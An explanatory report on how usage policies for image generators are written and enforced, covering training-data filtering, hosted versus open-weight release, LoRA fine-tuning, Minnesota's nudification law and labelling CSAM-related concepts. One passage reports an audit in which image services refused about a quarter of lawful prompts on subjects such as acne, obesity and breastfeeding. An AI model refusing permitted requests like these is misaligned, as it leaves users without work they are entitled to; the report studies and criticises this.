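# Enforcing content policies on released image-generation models, and the limits of filtering their training data

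## How image generators are trained, released and covered by usage policies

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images run on their owners' servers, while anyone can download Stable Diffusion, Flux or Qwen-Image. People use these models for illustration, advertising, design and amusement. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some people also make seriously harmful images, including sexual or nude images of real people who never consented (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that covers wholly or partly synthetic images as well as photographs.

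Developers' usage policies are written rules on what people may not use a model to generate. How far a developer can enforce these rules depends on how it trained the model and, even more, on how it released the model.

### The parts of a model

Most text-to-image models have three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. An image autoencoder compresses images into much smaller grids of numbers, called latents, and converts latents back into images. A denoising network starts from a latent of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the encoded prompt, until it produces the latent of a plausible image, which the autoencoder converts into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because earlier models worked directly on pixels, so training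 and generation took a lot of computation.

In Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the text encoder has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), the autoencoder about 127 million and the denoising network 20 billion, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). The autoencoder shrinks each side of the image eightfold and keeps 16 numbers for each cell of the smaller grid. It thus turns an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which holds about 3.1 million colour values, into a latent of about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth as many.

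Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder with frozen weights. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) describe this as the standard approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. The Qwen team came close to it, using a frozen language model as the text encoder and an existing autoencoder, but retraining the half of the autoencoder that turns latents back into images. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trace the choice of text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, through the language model T5 to the large language models common today.

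The text encoder retains what it learned from its own makers' training data. This matters for policy because removing violent images from the denoising network's training set doesn't change how the encoder processes violent words. Some generators don't use the three-part layout. The model in Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) handles text and images inside one network of more than 80 billion parameters, though it still produces the image by removing noise.

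### What training optimises

The raw material of training is a dataset of images with captions. For each pair, the training program compresses the image into a latent, picks a random time step, and mixes in random noise whose strength depends on that step. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the time step and the encoded caption, and has to estimate the noise. Training then nudges the weights so that the estimate improves. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, lightly adapted to show the dataset, the quantity to minimise is

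$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\epsilon,\;t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *x* is an image and *y* its caption, both drawn from the dataset *D*; *ε* is the noise and *t* the time step; *z<sub>t</sub>* is the latent of *x* after the program adds the noise; *τ(y)* is the encoded caption; and *ε<sub>θ</sub>* is the denoising network, with weights *θ*. The double bars denote the distance between the true noise and the estimate, and 𝔼 is the average over all the random choices. The caption helps the network distinguish noise from picture by indicating what the picture shows. Over many examples, the network learns to associate words with shapes, textures and arrangements.

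The formula does not distinguish permitted images from forbidden ones. At this stage, a developer controls what the model learns mainly by changing *D*, since a removed pair no longer contributes to the average. The other option is to change the weights afterwards with a different objective.

Zeng and colleagues report that most leading systems now use a newer variant, flow matching. Its network predicts a velocity, the difference between the clean latent and the noise, instead of the noise itself. The loss is still a squared error averaged over captioned images, so what follows about the dataset applies to both methods.

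### Why nobody checks the images by hand

Tencent's team started with more than 10 billion raw images and kept nearly 5 billion. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes cutting about 5 billion images to about 0.6 billion. Zeng and colleagues used only public datasets and still had 168 million images for their controlled experiments.

A person judging one image every second, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would get through 7.2 million images a year. At that rate, a dataset of 5 billion images would take almost 700 person-years. One second is optimistic for a question such as whether the person in a photograph is 17 or 19. When Creţu and colleagues needed reliable labels for one of their datasets, two of them labelled 2,000 images and stopped because of the cost.

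So developers leave most of the work to software, but that also takes time and computing power. LAION-2B-en is a collection of roughly 2 billion web images with English captions. Creţu and colleagues estimated that their most accurate detectors of children would take between 10 and 476 years to process it one image at a time, depending on the detector. Running many processors in parallel is much faster. With eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and a detector that needs less computation, they processed 34 million images in nine days.

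Outsiders can rarely check the result, because many developers that publish their weights do not publish their training data. Zeng and colleagues note that, for most leading models, developers have not disclosed even the sources and size of the dataset.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs only on the developer's servers, so every request passes through them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks this makes possible. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, examines the text and any uploaded images, then examines the finished image before the user sees it. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look through conversations later, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The company can replace a weak check, or the model itself, for all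 users at once.

OpenAI tested this arrangement on prompts it had written to provoke violations. One of the two models in this release, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced a safe image for 10.4% of the sexual-content prompts. The checks blocked 89.1%, and a violating image got through for 0.52%. Some blocks happen before any image exists, so a blocked prompt does not prove that the model alone would have produced a violation. Still, most of the protection in this category came from checks around the model, which stay on OpenAI's servers.

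An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer doesn't see users' prompts or images and can't refuse requests. The developer can release a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it. It can also take down its own download page, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have. Stable Diffusion 1.x was released in 2022, and three years later Creţu and colleagues still described it as popular for making synthetic CSAM.

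In practice, the two kinds of release overlap. Some hosted services let customers train the model further on their own examples, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o. And many people use open-weight models through a website that runs the model for them, so the website's operator can check requests even though the developer cannot.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new and much smaller set of examples *D*, with the same kind of objective as the original training. Illustrators fine-tune models on a style, and companies fine-tune them on their products. A variant called personalisation trains a model to depict one particular subject from a handful of pictures.

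Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with another file as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, which they first demonstrated on language models. Take one of the model's weight matrices, *W*<sub>0</sub>, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves it frozen and adds a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the full matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. For the language model GPT-3, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

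The file is small enough to share separately from the model. Anyone who has the original weights can add the correction, subtract it, or replace it with another.

Altering an image generator takes far less computation than training one. Creţu and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.x took hundreds of GPUs and tens of thousands of GPU hours. Their LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 images took 16 minutes on a single GPU, although the models they altered were smaller-scale versions that they had trained themselves.

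### Policies, licences and model cards

Three kinds of document that accompany models are easily confused: the usage policy, the terms of service and the licence. The usage policy lists prohibited content and uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. A usage policy binds users only through a contract or a licence. For a hosted model, this is normally the terms of service, which a customer accepts when opening an account. For an open-weight model, it is normally the licence, which legally permits people to copy, run and modify the weights on certain conditions.

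A model card, which the developer publishes alongside the model, describes what the model is for and which uses are out of scope. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service seldom refer to them, so an "out-of-scope" use in a model card carries less weight than a prohibited use in a policy. Some developers also write a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model itself should do, such as refusing certain requests, rather than what its users may do.

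Developers usually penalise users who break a usage policy by limiting their requests or banning their accounts. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman examined released the weights of their main models openly, and these penalties don't work against someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without an account. The developer can then only take legal action over the licence, and must first learn of the violation and find out who committed it.

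### Where someone can enforce a policy

Developers have several other places at which to give a policy effect, and some of the places belong to other people altogether.

| Point | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Remove images that depict chosen concepts before training (dataset filtering) |
| Weights | Developer | Change the trained model so that it stops generating a concept (concept erasure) |
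| Runtime filters | Whoever runs the model | Check prompts and finished images |
| Licence | Developer | Forbid certain uses and sue over violations |
| Hosting site | Sites that distribute models and LoRA files | Refuse or remove uploads |
| Law | Legislatures, regulators, police and courts | Punish people who make or share certain images; impose duties on companies |

A "concept" here is a property that an image either has or lacks, such as "contains a person under 18". *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) mentions further technical options, including safer text encoders and methods that steer the denoising steps during generation.

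The developer of a hosted model controls the first three rows and can keep adjusting them, while the developer of an open-weight model has to finish working on the data and weights before release. An open-weight developer can include a runtime filter with the download, but whoever runs the model can turn it off. Only the developer's choices about the training data and weights therefore take effect without anyone's later cooperation, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

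### Detection rate and false positive rate

Dataset filters and runtime filters both need a labeller, a person or program that decides whether an image depicts a concept or breaks a policy. Two numbers describe how well a labeller works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of images depicting the concept that the labeller correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of images *not* depicting the concept that it wrongly flags.

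Suppose a labeller checks ten images, five of which show a weapon. It flags four of those five, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags one of the other five, a photograph of an umbrella, so its false positive rate is 20%. A developer who deletes every flagged image will remove the umbrella photograph and miss one image of a weapon.

The two rates have different denominators, which makes a large difference when the concept is rare. If the same labeller processes a million images, of which 1% show a weapon, it catches 8,000 of the 10,000 weapon images and misses 2,000, which stay in the dataset. It also flags 20% of the other 990,000 images, so the developer discards 198,000 harmless images to remove 8,000 that show weapons. A stricter threshold for flagging would keep many of the harmless images but leave more weapon images in the dataset.

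## Why usage policies describe prohibited content vaguely

In 2022, when OpenAI began letting the public use its image generator DALL·E 2, its content policy prohibited images that were "not G-rated". G is the American film industry's rating for films suitable for all ages. The policy also listed forbidden subjects, including "shocking" content, which OpenAI explained as bodily fluids, obscene gestures and other profane subjects that may shock or disgust. Someone who wanted a picture of a surgeon at work, or a crucifixion for an altarpiece, could not tell from those words whether OpenAI would allow it.

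OpenAI has since changed its wording, but broad terms remain common across the industry. They cause more trouble for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release which images to remove from the training data. A hosted model's developer can decide what "shocking" means each time a request arrives.

### What the policies prohibit

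Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the guidelines that Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe had published by mid-2024. All five prohibited harassment and hate, violence, explicit sexual content and "shocking" content. All except Midjourney also prohibited deception. Only OpenAI and Midjourney mentioned non-explicit nudity, and only OpenAI restricted politics, health and spam.

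Riccio and colleagues call "shocking" and "deception" ambiguous and subjective. What shocks people depends on their culture and experience, and people disagree about how much exaggeration or omission is misleading. Their comparison of company policies is rough because they used a chat bot's terms for Stability AI and a help page about DALL·E 2 for OpenAI. A category missing from one of those pages may have appeared in another of the company's documents.

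The table below gives phrases that seven developers have used to describe sexual content. They come from OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines*, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, the acceptable use policies of Stability AI and xAI, and the licence for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev] model. Companies often revise these documents, so the table gives the date of the version each phrase comes from.

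| Developer | Version | Wording on sexual content | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" | How to tell from an image whether the person consented |
| Google | December 2024 | Sexually explicit content, such as content made for pornography or sexual gratification | What the image is for |
| Adobe | Mid-2024 | "pornographic material or explicit nudity" | Whether a nude in a painting is explicit |
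| Midjourney | Mid-2024 | "adult content" | Where adult content begins |
| Stability AI | July 2025 | Sexual intercourse, sexual acts and sexual violence | Whether nudity without a sexual act counts |
| Black Forest Labs | June 2025 | "unlawful or infringing content" | Which images the law forbids, which varies by country |
| xAI | January 2025 | Likenesses of people "in a pornographic manner" | Whether underwear or a swimsuit can be pornographic |

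OpenAI's policy has changed the most. In 2022 it defined prohibited content by what an image showed, such as nudity, blood or a rude gesture. By 2025 it focused on harm to people and no longer listed "shocking" content. This gives artists more room but makes the policy harder to apply to an image on its own. xAI's rules have become more specific. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a declaration in which the company describes its rules as prohibiting users from "nudifying real persons", that is, making realistic nude images of them from ordinary photographs.

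Developers also differ in how many things they prohibit. In April 2024, according to Klyman's survey, Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named six. DeepSeek and Together prohibited some types of sexual content broadly, while Meta and Mistral prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. A long list, such as Stability AI's with 44 entries, isn't necessarily precise, because a developer can make any entry as vague as "shocking".

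### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules, which state precisely in advance what people may not do, and standards, which are broad and have to be interpreted case by case. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow analysed the difference in *Rules versus Standards* (1992).

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. To set a speed limit, which is a rule, legislators have to study roads and accidents before anyone drives. If they ban excessive speed instead, which is a standard, a court does that work afterwards, for one driver on one road. A standard therefore takes less work to write than a rule, but more work each time someone has to apply it or guess what it means.

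The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Let *F<sub>R</sub>* and *F<sub>S</sub>* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and *c<sub>R</sub>* and *c<sub>S</sub>* the costs of each decision under them. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions, *n*, is large enough:

$$n > \frac{F_R - F_S}{c_S - c_R}$$

Suppose a precise definition costs $200,000 more to write than a vague one but saves ten cents per decision. It pays for itself after 2 million decisions. If a service's users made 4 billion images a week and only one in 10,000 raised a question under the policy, the company would recover the extra cost in five weeks.

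On this reasoning, image generators ought to have precise rules. But Kaplow also argues that standards suit conduct that varies a lot and seldom repeats, because writing detailed rules for it would waste effort on situations that never arise. Requests for nude pictures of real people come up constantly and seem worth defining carefully, while thousands of odder requests each come up once. A sensible policy would combine precise rules for the common cases with a broad standard for the rest.

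A prohibition can also be broad without being vague. "No nudity" covers medical diagrams and Botticelli's *Venus*, but people would mostly agree on which images it covers. With "nothing shocking", they could disagree about almost any unpleasant picture. Critics often object to breadth and vagueness together, but more precise wording fixes only the vagueness.

A developer doesn't always settle the meaning of its policy in the published text. If it uses a classifier to apply the policy, the examples and threshold it chooses decide many cases in advance, whatever the public wording. Dataset filtering leaves no image to be judged later, because the program keeps or removes each one before any user makes a request. So even if an open-weight developer publishes a vague standard, it has to filter its training data by a fixed rule.

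### Reasons for broad wording

Developers might prefer broad wording for several reasons, but the evidence comes mostly from the policies and not from the people who drafted them. It therefore shows more clearly how broad wording helps developers than what they intended.

The best-documented benefit of broad wording is that it covers cases nobody thought of. All 30 policies in Klyman's survey prohibited content that violates the law, and most prohibited content that interferes with the developer's operations. Klyman points out that such catch-all clauses cover unlisted risks and stay current as laws change. Specific wording is more awkward to revise. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with militaries easier, and anyone who compared the two versions could see the deletion. A company with a vaguer clause could have reinterpreted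 it without editing the policy.

A second possible motive is to stop people from working around a precise rule. If a policy prohibits only visible genitals, a user can ask for a real person in transparent underwear and stay within the rule. Precise thresholds in tax law similarly invite people to arrange their affairs just below them. But this motive is an inference. Klyman collects plenty of evidence that users get round filters by technical means, but this doesn't show that they exploit the wording of policies, since a filter can fail however well the policy is drafted. Someone running an open-weight model at home also has little need to exploit the wording, because the developer can't see what they make.

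Cultural and legal differences provide a more complicated explanation. For example, the Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek told users not to generate content "damaging the honor and interests of the state", wording that Klyman traces to Chinese regulatory guidance. An American company serving many countries could hardly list every local taboo, and a word like "shocking" seems broad enough to cover them all.

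Riccio and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that a vague word lets a developer apply its own values to users everywhere. They also suggest that America's Puritan history may influence what its companies treat as unsafe, though their evidence does not establish this. But they argue persuasively that a vague word adapts to local norms only if somebody applies it locally, whereas a single global filter will treat a bare-breasted ceremonial dancer the same way in every country.

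Context and consent are another source of difficulty. A picture that a woman commissioned of herself may be identical to a fake that her former partner made, so a list of prohibited body parts can't distinguish them. This is a strong reason for policies to consider more than the image, but not necessarily a reason for them to be vague. "Without the person's consent" is a fairly precise condition. It is hard to apply because the image doesn't show whether the person consented, and more careful drafting can't fix that.

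Klyman has circumstantial evidence that developers use these policies to protect themselves from legal and reputational risk. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions concern potentially illegal content, which he takes as a sign that developers want to reduce their liability. He also argues that policies shift responsibility from developers to users, and cites a clause in Meta's Llama licences that makes users cover the company's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. Reputation also seems to matter, since 26 of the policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Klyman infers that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to legal liability or the seriousness of a harm.

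These findings explain why companies' prohibitions are broad better than they explain why they are vague. A broad clause lets a company tell the press afterwards that it never allowed an embarrassing image. It may help less in a contract dispute, since courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

Finally, broad wording takes less work. A company can write "no harmful content" in minutes, but defining the harm, testing the definition on difficult images and revising it takes much longer. Kaplow's theory predicts this, but that doesn't show that any particular company chose broad wording to save money. The closest evidence concerns open-weight developers, whose policies averaged 24.5 prohibited uses, against 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests that a developer that often can't enforce a prohibition loses little by adding one. He also offers two other explanations,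 that open developers often use standard licences with long lists and that many open developers with no policy at all are missing from the average. The difference is also small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.1).

Developers can save further effort by copying an existing licence. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence at the time of the survey. A developer that reuses a licence also adopts its ambiguities, perhaps without having considered them.

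### The case against vagueness

Unpredictable refusals are the most obvious harm to users. Riccio and colleagues wrote 161 prompts about stigmatized people and subjects, such as illness, poverty, breastfeeding and artistic nudity. They gave each prompt to three Stability AI models, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and Midjourney. The services blocked about 24% of the 805 attempts. Most often they rejected the prompt before making an image. Sometimes they withheld the finished images, and Microsoft's service sometimes returned a black screen or blurred pictures.

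Among the prompts about physical appearance, the services most often blocked requests for a person with severe acne and for an obese person. Neither is easy to find in the published rules. None of the 16 categories in the comparison covered body size, and only OpenAI's list mentioned health. Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts and DALL-E 3 on Bing the most, although both Midjourney's and Microsoft's guidelines prohibited "shocking" content.

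The audit shows that a user who reads the policy learns little about what the service will refuse. The researchers deliberately chose sensitive subjects, so the 24% isn't a general refusal rate. It also doesn't prove that vague wording caused the refusals. A badly trained filter could reject a person with acne even under a clear policy. Companies may also tell a model to refuse requests that their usage policies don't forbid. Klyman notes that rules for a model's own behaviour are generally broader than usage policies.

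Vague wording also gives developers wide discretion. Klyman observes that developers alone decide what use is acceptable and rarely reveal how they enforce their policies. This makes it risky for outsiders to investigate. None of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so someone who tests a model's limits may lose their account. Riccio and colleagues reported that Midjourney was particularly hard to audit because repeatedly submitting prompts that the service flagged could have led to a ban.

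The same discretion can remove lawful images that people have good reasons to make. A ban on political images covers satire as well as fake campaign photographs, and a ban on images of disease can stop a clinic from illustrating a leaflet. Riccio and colleagues single out politics and health as areas where such restrictions may impede the free exchange of information. Klyman suggests that corporate customers' legal departments, wary of the uncertainty, may recommend models without use restrictions, which gives commercial developers a reason to have no policy.

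Broad wording is partly defensible because precise rules suppress lawful images too, and do so more consistently. A strict ban on nudity applies even to a breast-cancer charity, whereas a standard lets someone consider the purpose and make an exception. Google's December 2024 policy let it make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. That clause is itself a standard, and it seems hard to write as a precise rule.

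Another reply is that courts have applied words like "reasonable" for centuries without chaos. Kaplow's analysis suggests why: once a court has decided a case and published its reasons, its decision works like a rule for similar cases. The comparison is less favourable to developers, because a court hears both sides, gives its reasons and can be overruled, while a user whose prompt fails may see only an error message. A developer could narrow the gap by publishing borderline examples, with reasons, and by letting users appeal. This would keep the flexibility of a standard while making it easier to predict, and would take far less work than defining everything in advance. For an open-weight model, the examples would have to guide the people who build the training filter, because users would have no individual refusals to appeal.

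### Minnesota's attempt at a precise definition

In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law against software that makes realistic nude images of real people. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that wasn't shown in an unaltered image of an identifiable person. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

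The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from an older Minnesota statute on sexual offences, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. This list is far more precise than "sexual content", and someone could check an image against it without judging whether the image is tasteful or arousing.

The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, application or other software from letting users nudify images with it. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages. The only exemption is for tools that require "technical skill", defined as a person's substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in shaping the result. The law has no exception for consent or artistic value.

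Statements from August and September that the law is in effect are out of date. A federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, halted it on 2 October while the case continues, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, had sued on 27 July, and the law took effect on 1 August. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 4 September, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) correctly described it that day as still in effect.

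Neither court has settled whether the definition is too broad. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Frank ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* notes that he did not decide the free-speech question. The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

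xAI objects, first, to the list of body parts. It says the definition covers parts that people routinely display in public, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under the wording of the statute, a tool could break the law by putting a man from an office photograph into swimming trunks. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts that consequence and defends it. A competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, it argues, while a fully clothed person whom software puts into one has not. On this view the harm lies in taking away a person's choice about what to show, and the amount of visible skin is secondary.

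That answer is coherent and explains why the state would not simply shorten the list. If the list contained only genitals, a tool could legally produce humiliating pictures of classmates in their underwear. But it also means the law covers images most people wouldn't call nude, because the legislature made the rule precise by drawing the line well outside the worst cases.

A second objection is that the law has no exception for images with political, artistic, medical or other value. xAI's example is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that people may still make such a picture with ordinary editing software, because the law restricts a type of tool and not a type of content. It also argues that the realism requirement excludes parody, since nobody could reasonably take parody as fact.

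The second reply is overstated. The statute's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to the politician, not whether they would believe the scene took place. A photorealistic picture of a senator boxing a bear could be obvious satire and still show a chest that viewers take to be his. The first reply is stronger, although it leaves a satirist who can't draw or edit photographs with fewer means of expression than one who can.

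xAI argues that the law stops adults from altering pictures of themselves or of willing partners. The state answers that they can take a real nude photograph instead, and that the great majority of nudified images are not consensual, so banning the tool prevents much more harm than legitimate use. The legislature chose a less accurate rule that it could enforce. Adding "without consent" would have allowed consensual uses, but it would have required the software's owner to establish consent, which can't be determined from an image.

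xAI also complains that a company is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the ban. The state replies with the company's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. To the state, these numbers prove that xAI knows how to find misuse and has failed to stop it. They fit xAI's account as well, since a company that made no effort would suspend nobody. How many prohibited images got through undetected would be more informative, and the figures don't include that.

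The two sides also disagree about when the law should intervene. xAI points to existing laws, including Minnesota's earlier law on deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, as less restrictive alternatives. The state answers that the software injures a person's dignity when it makes the image, and that laws against spreading such images don't stop the harm at its source. Frank was sympathetic, calling the choice to prohibit these tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The US Justice Department has sided with xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

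xAI runs Grok Imagine on its own servers and, according to eWeek, had already modified its image tools for Minnesota users by the time Frank considered the injunction. A developer of open weights could not modify copies that people had already downloaded. The statute applies to whoever "owns or controls" the software, and it is unclear whether a developer still controls a copy on somebody else's computer. Installing a model and combining it with a LoRA file takes some knowledge, but the software may then produce the image on its own. Installation alone probably wouldn't qualify for the law's technical skill exemption, which requires skill in shaping the result.

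## Turning a policy into labels for images

A policy written for people seldom translates directly into a rule for which images a filter should remove. If the policy says "no violence", whoever builds the filter has to decide whether that covers a boxing match, a war photograph from a history book, a cartoon cat under a falling piano, and a bruised face with no attacker visible. If the policy's writers never considered such images, the builder decides for them, often without announcing it.

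### Concepts and labelling functions

Creţu and colleagues define a concept *c* as a yes-or-no property *P<sub>c</sub>* and a labelling function *L<sub>c</sub>*. The function returns True if an image *x* depicts an object with the property, and False otherwise. For the concept "wearing glasses", the property is having glasses on the face.

A developer may want to remove several concepts at once. If *C′* is the set of unwanted concepts and *D* the original dataset of images *x* with captions *y*, the pairs to remove are

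$$D_{C'} = \{(x,y)\in D : L_c(x)=\text{True for at least one } c\in C'\}$$

and the developer trains the model on what is left, *D* \ *D<sub>C′</sub>*.

The labelling function in this definition never makes a mistake. A real labeller only approximates it, and the detection rate and false positive rate measure how closely. Calculating either rate requires knowing the correct label for each test image. That is easy for "wearing glasses", but two people may disagree about whether an image is "shocking" without either being wrong, so it isn't clear what a classifier's accuracy would mean for that label.

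Friedrich and colleagues instead call an image unsafe if a chosen classifier flags it. This let them label 7.94 million images without first settling what "unsafe" means. But a dataset with "0% unsafe images" is only one in which that classifier flags nothing, and another classifier may still flag many of its images.

### "Person under 18" and "sexually explicit conduct"

American law defines CSAM as any image of "sexually explicit conduct" involving someone under 18. This definition contains two concepts. Image generators can combine concepts they learned from separate images, so Creţu and colleagues argue that removing CSAM alone is probably not enough. The developer should also remove one of the two concepts completely, and has to consider which one a labeller can recognise.

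Labeling images as showing a "person under 18" requires deciding which depictions count, even though the age limit is exact. Creţu and colleagues use a definition by Kireev and colleagues that covers any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a body. They include fictional depictions because a model might otherwise learn a child's shape from a sculpture and combine it with realistic skin. They include partial bodies because an abusive image need not show the whole child. The legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies by country, so a developer who copied one country's criminal law would get a different filter.

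Even this definition depends on a person's actual age, which an image doesn't show. A 17-year-old in a photograph can look the same as a 19-year-old, and a drawn character has only an apparent age and perhaps one given by the artist. In practice the property becomes "looks under 18", and the developer has to choose what to do with people who might be over or under 18. Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. A filter could use a similar margin, but it would discard many pictures of young adults because it can't check their ages.

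"Sexually explicit conduct" is harder to label. The federal statute lists several sexual acts, which a labeller could look for, but it also includes the "lascivious exhibition" of certain body parts. To decide whether an exhibition is lascivious, people have to weigh the setting, the pose and the apparent purpose against each other. Filtering adult sexual content raises similar problems with images such as a life-drawing class, a medical illustration, or a film still of a couple under a sheet. The builder could write a rule for each, but other unusual images would need more rules.

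Creţu and colleagues therefore chose to filter out images of children, which they consider a narrower and less ambiguous concept. This makes the filter easier to define and test but also removes a great many harmless pictures.

### Facts that the image does not show

Some policy terms describe what is in a picture. Others describe how someone made it, who agreed to it or what someone will do with it, and a labeller can't determine these facts from the picture alone.

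| Policy term | What a labeller can look for | What it would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Uncovered body parts | Little, once the policy lists the parts |
| Blood | Blood on a person or object | Whether it is real, if the policy exempts stage make-up |
| Person under 18 | Apparent age | Date of birth |
| Real person's likeness | A face | Whom the face resembles, and how closely |
| Lack of consent | Very little | Whether the person agreed to the image and to its use |
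| Deception | A realistic scene | Whether the event happened, and what the publisher claims |
| Harassment | A demeaning picture | Whom it targets, and who sends it to them |
| Intended use | Very little | What the user plans to do |

A labelling function takes only the image as input, so it must give identical images the same label. Suppose 1,000 intimate photographs look alike in every relevant way, but 300 of them were shared without the subject's consent. A filter that removes all 1,000 loses 700 legitimate images, and one that keeps all 1,000 leaves 300 abusive images in the dataset. Training the filter better can't improve on this choice unless the images contain some clue about consent.

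Hosted services have more information to work with, since they can also check the user's request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model produced 685 images that broke the company's policy. The prompt check caught 60 of these that the image check missed. Some of those misses may have been ordinary errors, but the result shows that checking the prompt can help. A dataset filter can check the caption and the web address, although a caption such as "my girlfriend at the beach" doesn't show whether she agreed to the photo's publication.

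A company with access to both text and images may still decide not to judge some categories from images. For example, OpenAI's documentation for its omni-moderation model, which developers use to screen content, lists harassment as a category that the model checks only in text.

A developer that can't test images for the prohibited thing may filter for something visible instead. It can remove all nudity to prevent non-consensual nudity, or all recognisable politicians to prevent political deception. Minnesota's legislators made a similar substitution when they banned nudification tools without an exception for consent. A developer that filters out nudity should separately measure how well the filter detects it and how many harmless nudes are removed for each abusive one, because even a 99% detection rate doesn't show how many of the removed images were harmless.

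### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Older image classifiers learn a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. When a company changes its policy, it has to collect new examples and train the classifier again. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models, which take an image and some text as input and produce text. The company can include its policy in the input text and, in principle, change the rules by editing that text.

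LlavaGuard is one of these. Its nine categories are:

- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm or cruelty
- sexual content
- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons or substance abuse
- self-harm
- animal cruelty
- disasters or emergencies

Friedrich and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on their 7.94 million images. Weapons or substance abuse accounted for 37.5% of the images it flagged, nudity for 27.9%, hate for 3.2%, criminal planning for 0.7% and self-harm for 0.2%. The categories that depend most on context were thus rare among the flagged images, but we can't tell from the counts whether the corpus contained few such images or LlavaGuard failed to recognise them.

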